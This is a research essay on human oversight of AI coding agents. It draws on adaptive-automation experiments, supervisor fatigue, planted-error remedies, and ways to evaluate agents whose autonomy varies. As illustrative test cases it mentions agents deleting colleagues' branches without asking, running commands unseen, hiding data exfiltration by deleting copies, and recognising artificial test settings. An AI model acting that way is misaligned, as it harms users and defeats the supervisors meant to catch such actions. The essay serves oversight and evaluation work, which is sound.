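In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman's group ran a simple flight simulation in which people steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor. The monitor sometimes missed malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch. The results appear in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from the US Navy's research. People without pilot training caught over 75% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges unaided, but only about 32% of those the automation missed. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots' detection rate fell less, from about 70% to 55%.

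Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual control helps people notice automation failures. The experiment ran over three 30-minute sessions. In one group, the engine task stayed automated throughout. In a second, everyone took it over for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then gave it back. In a third, only people whose detection of failures had fallen below a set level did so. All the groups detected failures poorly for the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the second and third groups caught significantly more failures than the first.

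The conference papers in Morrison's collection report that 18 people without pilot training detected an average of about 35% of automation failures before the manual period and about 62% after it. In the first ten minutes after the automation resumed, people who had done the task by hand caught about 60% of failures, compared with about 30% for the control group. The advantage then shrank. In a further experiment, a second manual period restored it, and pilots showed a similar pattern.

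These percentages are rough because the study had only 18 people in three groups. The manual period gave people both a change from watching and ten minutes of practice at spotting malfunctions, so it is unclear which helped. The malfunctions were also common enough to count in every ten-minute block, whereas a coding agent may go weeks without a dangerous mistake.

At least one later experiment did not find the lasting benefit. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (2007), a dissertation that Mouloua supervised, reports that people detected more malfunctions and responded faster while they had manual control, "but without adaptive recovery". The improvement apparently ended when the automation came back. A designer should therefore treat a lasting benefit as plausible but not assured.

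### How often control can change

Changing control every ten minutes seems to do little harm. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) had 24 people without pilot training do all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated, then by hand again. While one task was automated, they did better on the other two, though the improvement shrank as they gained practice. When they took back the automated task, they did no worse than before.

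More frequent changes may be harder on people. In another of the Navy experiments, steering could be automated for two minutes at a time, between three and ten times in a 20-minute session. Performance was worse with more changes, though the drop was slightly smaller when people started the changes themselves. The analysis was preliminary, and people who were already struggling may have asked for help more often. *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995) tested pilots on cycles as short as 15 seconds, a pace that has led people to report more work. Fifteen seconds is also too short for a supervisor to practise a task such as repairing a database.

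The Navy experiments each covered at most two hours of work, so they cannot show whether manual periods preserve skill over months. Hilburn cautions in *Dynamic Decision Aiding* that the evidence for better monitoring and retained manual skill comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Judging a change to a customer database takes more reasoning than noticing that a gauge is out of range.

The engine task resembles reviewing an agent's work more than programming. The nearest equivalent would be for the developer to review a set of changes and write down her verdict before seeing what the reviewing model found. The model could still block a dangerous action, so she would lose no protection. She could do this on a fixed schedule, because the fixed manual period worked about as well as the one that depended on each person's score.

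### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a supervisor becomes worse at judging an agent when it does the work, because she has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or doubt an answer. She then approves more of what the agent proposes. If its developer treats her approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, future agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and she will check even less. This last step is a prediction, and it depends on how companies use the approvals.

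The 2025 and 2026 research they cite supports the earlier steps only indirectly:

- **Doctors:** A study at several hospitals in 2025 warned that doctors who used AI during colonoscopies might lose skill. This is close to supervision because the doctor has to notice something abnormal. But the study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the result.
- **Essay writers:** In a 2025 experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connections between brain regions, as measured by EEG. People who put less effort into an essay might show the same pattern without any lasting loss.
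- **Developers:** A 2026 study found that experienced developers relied on agents too heavily, for example when working in a programming language that was new to them. They could hardly have lost a skill they had never had.

Some developers and a doctor have also written that using AI dulled their attention or judgement, but people who noticed no change have less reason to write about it. None of this research followed the supervisors of agents for months to see whether they became worse at catching errors.

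Most of this evidence is about handing work over rather than overseeing it. A developer who let an agent write all her code without reading it would presumably lose skill at least as fast as one who reviewed every line. If so, reviewing less won't protect a developer's skill, but writing some of the code herself might.

### The proposed remedies

Most of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend come from earlier research in other settings.

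| Remedy | What it involves | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | The supervisor writes down her decision before seeing the agent's | Experiments with AI decision aids |
| Planted errors | The program inserts known mistakes to see whether she catches them | Airport X-ray screening |
| Breaks | She has to stop after a long session | Laboratory research on rest and attention |
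| Rotation | She moves between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Research on bored operators of uncrewed vehicles |
| Practice without the agent | She regularly does the underlying work herself | Proposals for keeping expertise; the Navy experiments are the nearest test |
| A separate reviewer | The person who approves does not benefit from approval | An analysis of what effective oversight requires |

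They mark only two measures as new. These track whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, and whether the agent's style changes as the reviewer tires, for example by becoming easier to skim. Neither measure has been tested yet, and the older remedies still need testing with agents.

The developer whose agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server could have benefited from recording her own view before seeing the command. If she had written "three old branches, all on my machine", the program could have compared her note with the 14 remote branches on the agent's list. The note would also have kept her from taking that list as her starting point. But writing a note takes time, so it makes more sense before a deletion than before a test run.

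Planted errors directly measure how well people review requests, provided that approving one does no harm, as in Anthropic's study with paid testers. They also make bad requests more frequent, which may keep people looking. One of the Navy experiments suggests planting them irregularly, because people missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, than when it varied. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, rotation or retraining. A single miss is too little evidence to act on, because even a developer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will miss at least two out of four about 18% of the time.

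A separate reviewer is the hardest remedy for a small team to adopt. The developer who started the agent wants the task finished, so she gains from approving its work. A colleague has less reason to approve it too easily, but he knows less about the task and needs longer to catch up. The team could reserve separate review for production systems, where a mistake would do enough damage to justify his time.

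### Objections to making people practise

People may adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study the effects. The difference from search engines is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. We could learn more about whether they do by following the same supervisors for a year.

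Better tools can solve only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that they would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that judging them takes the skills a supervisor may be losing. Better tools also can't relieve a supervisor's fatigue. Still, Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompts cut the approval of unsafe requests by more than half. No one has evidence that good for practice sessions with agents, so a team that has to choose should improve its prompts first.

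Mitchell and colleagues also say that making human oversight unnecessary through better-aligned AI would rely on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Automated review may already be more reliable than a trained person, which is a more immediate challenge to the case for human oversight. If practice improved Anthropic's testers by the same proportion as it improved the people in the Navy experiment, they would catch about 24% of dangerous commands instead of 13.6%, still far below the classifier's 89%.

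This is a strong argument against training people to compete with a classifier on routine commands. It is a much weaker argument against practising repairs, because a classifier that blocks bad commands does not restore a database after it misses one. If the agent cannot fix the damage, somebody on the team has to. Practice time is therefore better spent on taking over from the agent than on approving its commands.

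Users may also reject the extra effort. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people like systems less when the systems reduce overreliance. Letting people decline may be a reasonable compromise. In one of the Navy experiments, some participants had to take the engine task back when their detection fell too low, while others could refuse. The first results showed no clear advantage for either arrangement, but the analysis was unfinished.

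### A schedule for one team

Developers who use agents for most of their work on an online shop should keep practising the tasks that any of them might have to take over when an agent fails, such as finding the cause of an outage, restoring the database or repairing the login code. They can leave renaming files and writing routine tests to the agents.

In this invented schedule, each developer does one non-urgent repair without the agent every two weeks, which takes her two extra hours. Every quarter, she does a two-hour drill in which an agent stops halfway through a change to a copy of the shop's system and she has to finish or reverse it. Twice a month, at irregular times, she receives a planted error that takes about five minutes to deal with. The team works 46 weeks a year.

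| Practice | Working time | Preparation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs without the agent | 6 people × 23 repairs × 2 extra hours = 276 | None | 276 |
| Takeover drills | 6 people × 4 drills × 2 hours = 48 | 4 × 3 hours = 12 | 60 |
| Planted errors | 6 people × 24 errors × 5 minutes = 12 | 12 × 1 hour = 12 | 24 |
| Total | 336 | 24 | 360 |

The team works 11,040 hours a year at 40 hours a week each, so the schedule takes about 3.3% of its time. The two-week interval is a guess, because the older experiments give no interval for keeping a skill. Most of that time goes to the repairs, so they need the strongest justification.

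Suppose the developers spend 300 hours a year taking over from agents that have failed. The shop is also down for four hours a year while they fix serious failures, and the company values each hour of downtime at 100 hours of work. Together, the takeovers and downtime are equivalent to 300 + 4 × 100, or 700, hours of work a year. The repairs make up for the time they take only if they shorten takeovers by at least 276/700, or about 39%. The drills need to shorten them by only about 9%.

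The team can test this with a six-month trial before committing itself. Three of the six developers, chosen at random, do the fortnightly repairs, and all six do the drills. The fortnightly repairs are worth keeping only if the developers who did them finish the drills correctly at least 39% faster than the other three. If they don't, the team could try monthly repairs, which would take 144 hours and need an improvement of about 21%. With only three people in each group, one person's bad day could decide the result, so a company with several such teams should combine their results.

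If an outage would do this shop very little harm, the 400 hours for downtime drop out of the calculation. The fortnightly repairs would then have to shorten takeovers by 92% to be worthwhile, which practice is unlikely to achieve. The drills would need a 20% improvement, so they might still be worthwhile.

The planted errors are meant to improve review, which drill times don't measure. The team should stop planting errors if developers catch no more of them after a year. It should also stop if developers catch more planted errors but let through as many real mistakes as before, because they have then probably learned only to recognise the planted ones.

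## Testing an agent that changes its autonomy

The shop's drills and planted errors test its developers. Someone deciding whether an agent is fit for use has to test the agent and its supervisor together, because oversight fails if the supervisor doesn't read a well-timed question or if the agent runs a command without showing it to her. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *HAS-Bench* that benchmarks for autonomous agents have mostly measured whether the agent can complete a task. That leaves out most of what an evaluator needs to know about an agent whose autonomy varies.

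### What a completion rate hides

Suppose two coding agents each complete 90 of 100 test tasks, and 20 of the tasks contain one step that the agent should ask about. Agent A asks about 19 of these steps but also asks 30 needless questions. Agent B asks about only eight of them and asks no needless questions. If B deleted colleagues' branches in the other 12 tasks, the code would still pass its tests, so both agents would still score 90 out of 100. At four minutes per question, A would also take up 196 minutes of its supervisor's time, compared with 32 for B.

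The final state can look safe even if the agent did something unsafe earlier in the task. For example, an agent might copy customer records to a public server and delete the copies before it finishes. Wu, Huang and colleagues therefore check every action as well as the final state.

Completion rates also don't measure how the person changes. Mirsky and colleagues warn that immediate success can conceal lasting misconceptions and excessive dependence. They would judge trust by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, not by whether people approve of the system. Researchers have seldom followed people long enough to detect lasting changes. None of the 35 studies that Johnson pooled measured long-term skill, and only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

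### What to measure

To count missed and needless changes in autonomy level, an evaluator must first decide when a change was due. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests coding agents on repairs interrupted by faults in their environment. It defines the point at which the agent has enough evidence that it cannot get past the fault. An agent that keeps issuing fruitless commands after that point has missed a handover. One that stops earlier, or gives up on a fault it could have repaired, has handed over needlessly.

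Trinh and colleagues combine both kinds of mistake in one score. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent cannot get a high score by asking 50 questions per task, because its precision would be close to zero. But the score treats all questions as equally important. Agent A has a precision of 19/49 and a recall of 19/20, so it scores 0.55. Agent B scores slightly higher, at 0.57, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 8/20, even though it deleted 12 branches.

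*Act or Escalate?* (2026) instead weighs the harm from an error against the time a person spends answering questions. If a needless question takes four minutes and failing to ask a necessary one loses x minutes on average, A's mistakes lose 120 + x minutes and B's lose 12x. A is better when x is above about 11 minutes, which is likely when the missed question is about deleting a branch but not when it is about a file name. The paper also reports that whether a model overestimates or underestimates its accuracy depends on the model and the subject, so a company should test an agent on the kind of work it will do there.

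The time to a useful intervention runs from when there was enough evidence to act until the action that changed the outcome. The supervisor's first click is a poor end point because, like a driver's first touch on the wheel, it may not change the outcome. The evaluator should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the average, because late interventions probably account for much of the damage.

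An evaluator can measure errors after a handover by hiding a mistake in the work before someone takes it over. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) does this with agents that take over a partly completed computer task. Some are told that the earlier steps contain serious errors, but not where or what kind, and others are told nothing. An agent that repairs the error only when told about it has trouble noticing it, and one that fails either way may also have trouble finding or repairing it. The same test would work with developers, and is worth running because O'Hara and Higgins found only limited research on how operators recover when adaptive automation fails.

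Two takeovers are comparable only if they start from the same point. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) holds the earlier work and the handover point fixed while it compares the models that take over. *Handoff Debt* (2026) also counts how much text the new agent processes and how many steps it takes, because two agents may both finish a repair even if one rediscovered nearly everything the previous agent had learned. Both papers study agents taking over from other agents, so their methods are more useful here than their scores.

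Control also has to go back to the agent. In one mode of *ProSoftArena* (2026), a human expert takes over after seeing a critical error, corrects it and returns control. In another, the agent requests help and gives a reason. An evaluator should test both modes and check whether the agent overwrites the expert's correction.

To test how an agent handles silence, the evaluator can run the same task with a quick answer to the agent's question, a late answer and no answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for exchanges between people and agents, lets an agent give a question a default that applies if no answer comes in time. A test should include an answer that arrives a minute after the default has taken effect. The evaluator then counts unauthorised actions and checks whether the agent left any locks or half-finished changes behind.

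Tests should measure repeated switching separately, for example by counting changes per hour and changes reversed within five minutes. Johnson mentions a study in which people distrusted automation that changed modes too often or for no clear reason. Each supervisor should have separate counts, because an average can hide one whose agent switches constantly. In a robot experiment reported in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), when the system alone controlled the autonomy level, it switched rarely and about equally often for different operators.

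Total human time should include the time the supervisor takes to return to her earlier pace on her own work. To measure this, the evaluator can give her a second task with a measurable pace, such as checking invoices, and stop timing when she is working as fast as before.

### Comparing the agent with something

These measurements need a comparison. Wilson and Russell, for instance, report that help triggered by physiological signals improved performance, but a designer also needs to know whether other help would have worked as well. Human-factors researchers have developed four useful comparison groups.

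| Comparison group | What the automation does | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed low | Always works at the lowest level | Whether more autonomy does harm |
| Fixed high | Always works at the highest level | Whether involving the person does any good |
| Random switching | Changes as often, at random moments | Whether the timing matters |
| Yoked control | Follows the schedule that another participant's session produced | Whether the timing matters when the pattern of changes is identical |

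*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compares two fixed levels of autonomy with a variable one. In one group the agent needed approval for every message, in another it sent every message without approval, and in the third it needed approval only when it detected potentially sensitive information. This comparison can show whether variable autonomy differs from the two extremes, but not whether the same number of approvals at other moments would have worked equally well.

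In the NASA experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, the loop changed control about 69 times in 16 minutes under negative feedback, or once every 14 seconds. Changes that frequent might have improved tracking whatever triggered them, so the important comparison is with the yoked control group, which received a copied schedule of changes.

| Group (12 people each) | Tracking error | Reported workload |
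|---|---|---|
| Own EEG controlled the changes | 8.55 | 63.70 |
| Copy of another person's schedule | 11.06 | 88.04 |
| Random schedule | 10.45 | 88.50 |

The yoked group had the same amount of automation and the same number of turns at the joystick, but its error was 29% higher. The difference therefore probably came from matching the changes to the person. The averages cover both feedback rules, but the advantage of matching appeared under negative feedback, as the researchers had predicted.

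Yoking can also isolate the workload added by choosing when to use automation. In the button experiment by Bailey and colleagues, people with the button rated their workload at 73.5, compared with 60.5 for their yoked partners. Most people used the automation about 7% of the time, but some used it up to 40%. This variation between pairs may have hidden other differences, so a yoked test needs a fair number of pairs.

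### A yoked test for a coding agent

A coding agent usually asks because an action is risky, whereas the NASA loop responded to the person. If two developers gave the agent the same task, the risky command might be the 40th action in both sessions, and the schedule copied from one to the other would be well timed by accident. Paired developers therefore need different tasks of similar length, with the risky command at a different point in each.

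1. Sixty developers form 30 pairs. In each pair, one upgrades a library and the other repairs a payment page, and half the pairs swap these roles. Everyone works in a copy of a real project, where one planted dangerous command has no effect.
2. The first developer's agent asks whenever its trigger detects a risk. The program records the position of each prompt, such as the 12th, 31st and 58th actions.
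3. The partner's agent asks at the same positions, whatever the action is, and runs everything else without asking.
4. The evaluator compares how many planted commands each group stopped, and how much human time the sessions took.

Two further groups work at fixed levels. The results below are invented, for sessions of 100 actions.

| Agent | Prompts | Dangerous command causes a prompt | Developer refuses it if asked | Dangerous commands stopped |
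|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| Asks when its trigger detects a risk | 12 | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Copied schedule | 12 | 12% | 40% | 5% |
| Never asks | 0 | 0% | Not applicable | 0% |

Asking 12 times at irrelevant moments stops 5% of the dangerous commands, and asking at the right moments stops 36%. The agent that always asks does worse than the variable one because its supervisors have stopped reading its requests. An evaluator would miss this by comparing the variable agent only with one that never asks.

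With 30 developers in each group, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 36% versus 5%. Distinguishing 36% from 25% would require nearly 300 developers in each group, because each session produces only one yes-or-no result.

### How much a small sample can show

The 17% miss rate for overeager actions in Claude Code's auto mode is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, is roughly 9% to 30%. If the true rate were 9.4%, we would expect about five misses, give or take two, so nine would be near the upper end of what chance produces. If it were 29.7%, we would expect about 15, give or take three, and nine would be near the lower end. A second product that missed 12% of 52 cases could easily be no better.

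A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. With no misses in 52 cases, the true rate could still be almost 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases, and more if the agent misses any.

| Misses found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
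|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The cases must also be independent. Three hundred versions of the same branch deletion mostly repeat one test, because an agent that handles one version will probably handle the others too. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 versions of each of ten scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. With the usual correction, the evaluator divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.2 and gets the equivalent of about 44 independent cases.

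### Planting rare cases

Planting dangerous actions in a safe copy of a project is much quicker than waiting for them to occur in normal use. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need about 600 days, or 300,000 actions, to produce 300 dangerous ones. Somebody would also have to find the dangerous actions that the agent ran without asking, because those leave no refusal in the log.

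Simulation can help find cases to plant. Records of ordinary behaviour may contain no rare, safety-critical actions, so Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, query a simulated driver instead. They use the results to build a simple model of how people respond, then calculate whether the automation can stay safe whichever modelled response occurs. The guarantee fails if a person does something outside the model, so they propose checking the result against the full simulation and adding any missing behaviour to the model.

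However, planting failures makes people more watchful. In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, people caught 90.9% of automation failures when 35% of the critical events were failures, but 79.6% when only 10% were. Tests with people should therefore plant about one failure per session and use more sessions, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. A classifier that starts each session afresh doesn't have this problem, so an evaluator can give it hundreds of separate cases. A model may still recognise that a setting is artificial, for example if a customer database has only three customers, which is a reason to copy real projects.

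The evaluator then has to combine the result with how often dangerous actions occur in ordinary use. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and 5% of dangerous actions get through, one action in 20,000 does harm. An agent that takes 500 actions a day would do harm about once every 40 days.

### Results with simulated supervisors

*HAS-Bench* gives the most detailed recent results on different levels of human involvement. It has 397 tasks in six areas and uses a language model to simulate the human. The table shows the share of tasks GPT-4.1 completed in two of these areas.

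| Area | Agent alone | Equal partners | Person volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Results look better with each increase in the person's involvement, but the last increase changed many outcomes in both directions. When the setting moved from equal partnership to volunteered information, the agent completed 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 13 it had previously completed. Coding accounted for 19 of the gains and six of the losses. Research had eight gains and seven losses, about what we would expect from chance. The volunteered-information setting also supplied predefined, relevant information at a fixed point, so the improvement may come from that information rather than from giving the person more authority.

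Having the simulated person do more of the work did not reliably help. Llama 3.1 8B completed 1.7% of coding tasks both with and without the person, who took 41% of the steps. In research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 seldom involved the person. It delivered a proposal in 87% of these tasks, but none of the proposals passed.

The safety result is encouraging but rests on few cases. On 35 tasks that required authorisation, equal partnership raised the share of tasks with no unauthorised protected action by an average of 26.9 percentage points across five models. Even a perfect score on 35 tasks would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%. The models are also old, and GPT-4.1 served as one of the agents, the usual simulated person and the judge. A simulated person answers every question and has no other work to return to, so these results cannot measure the human time involved.

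### Watching the agent after release

Once people use the agent for real work, the company can track approval rates, review times and permission settings. It should track these separately for each kind of action and follow the same people over time. Otherwise, a change in the work or the users can look like a change in how carefully people review the agent's actions. The most useful figure for permission settings is the share of commands that standing rules allow without a prompt. This share may rise because people trust the agent with safe work or because they no longer want to be asked.

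*CHAP* proposes tracking how often an agent declines to act and passes the matter to a person. Too many such cases may indicate missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits on the agent's autonomy. The company should also track the share of the agent's questions that are settled by a default because nobody answered. If that share rises, the agent is increasingly working without supervision, even though it still asks questions.

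A falling intervention rate is easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, supervisors intervened in 5% of sessions in January and 2.5% in June.

| | Sessions with a mistake | Mistakes the supervisor notices | Intervention rate | Unnoticed mistakes per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 50% | 5% | 50 |
| June, if the agent improved | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 25 |
| June, if attention fell | 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 75 |

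The intervention rate is the same in both versions of June, but one has three times as many unnoticed mistakes. The fall in interventions among Anthropic's own employees is ambiguous in the same way. Somebody other than the supervisor can tell the two versions apart by auditing a random sample of finished sessions. In 200 sessions, the auditor would expect to find about five unnoticed mistakes if the agent improved and about 15 if the supervisor's attention fell.

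### A checklist for the evaluator

| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The agent asks when it should | No misses in about 300 independent planted cases, for a claim that it misses fewer than 1% |
| It seldom asks needlessly | The number of needless questions on ordinary tasks, with the minutes they take |
| Help comes in time | Times from sufficient evidence to the action that changed the outcome, including the slowest tenth |
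| People can take over | Success at finding and repairing a hidden earlier mistake, with and without a warning |
| The agent can take the work back | Tests in which it continues without overwriting the person's corrections |
| Silence is safe | Runs with late and missing answers, with no unauthorised action and no half-finished change |
| The level is stable | Changes and quick reversals per hour for each supervisor, including when the trigger is close to its threshold |
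| The agent saves human time | Total time, including recovery, compared with agents at fixed low and high levels |
| Its changes are well timed | Better results than a yoked group with the same number of prompts |
| Supervisors stay attentive | Steady catch rates for rare planted errors, and audits of finished sessions over several months |
| Supervisors keep their skills | Results on the same kind of task without the agent, before they start using it and again after several months |
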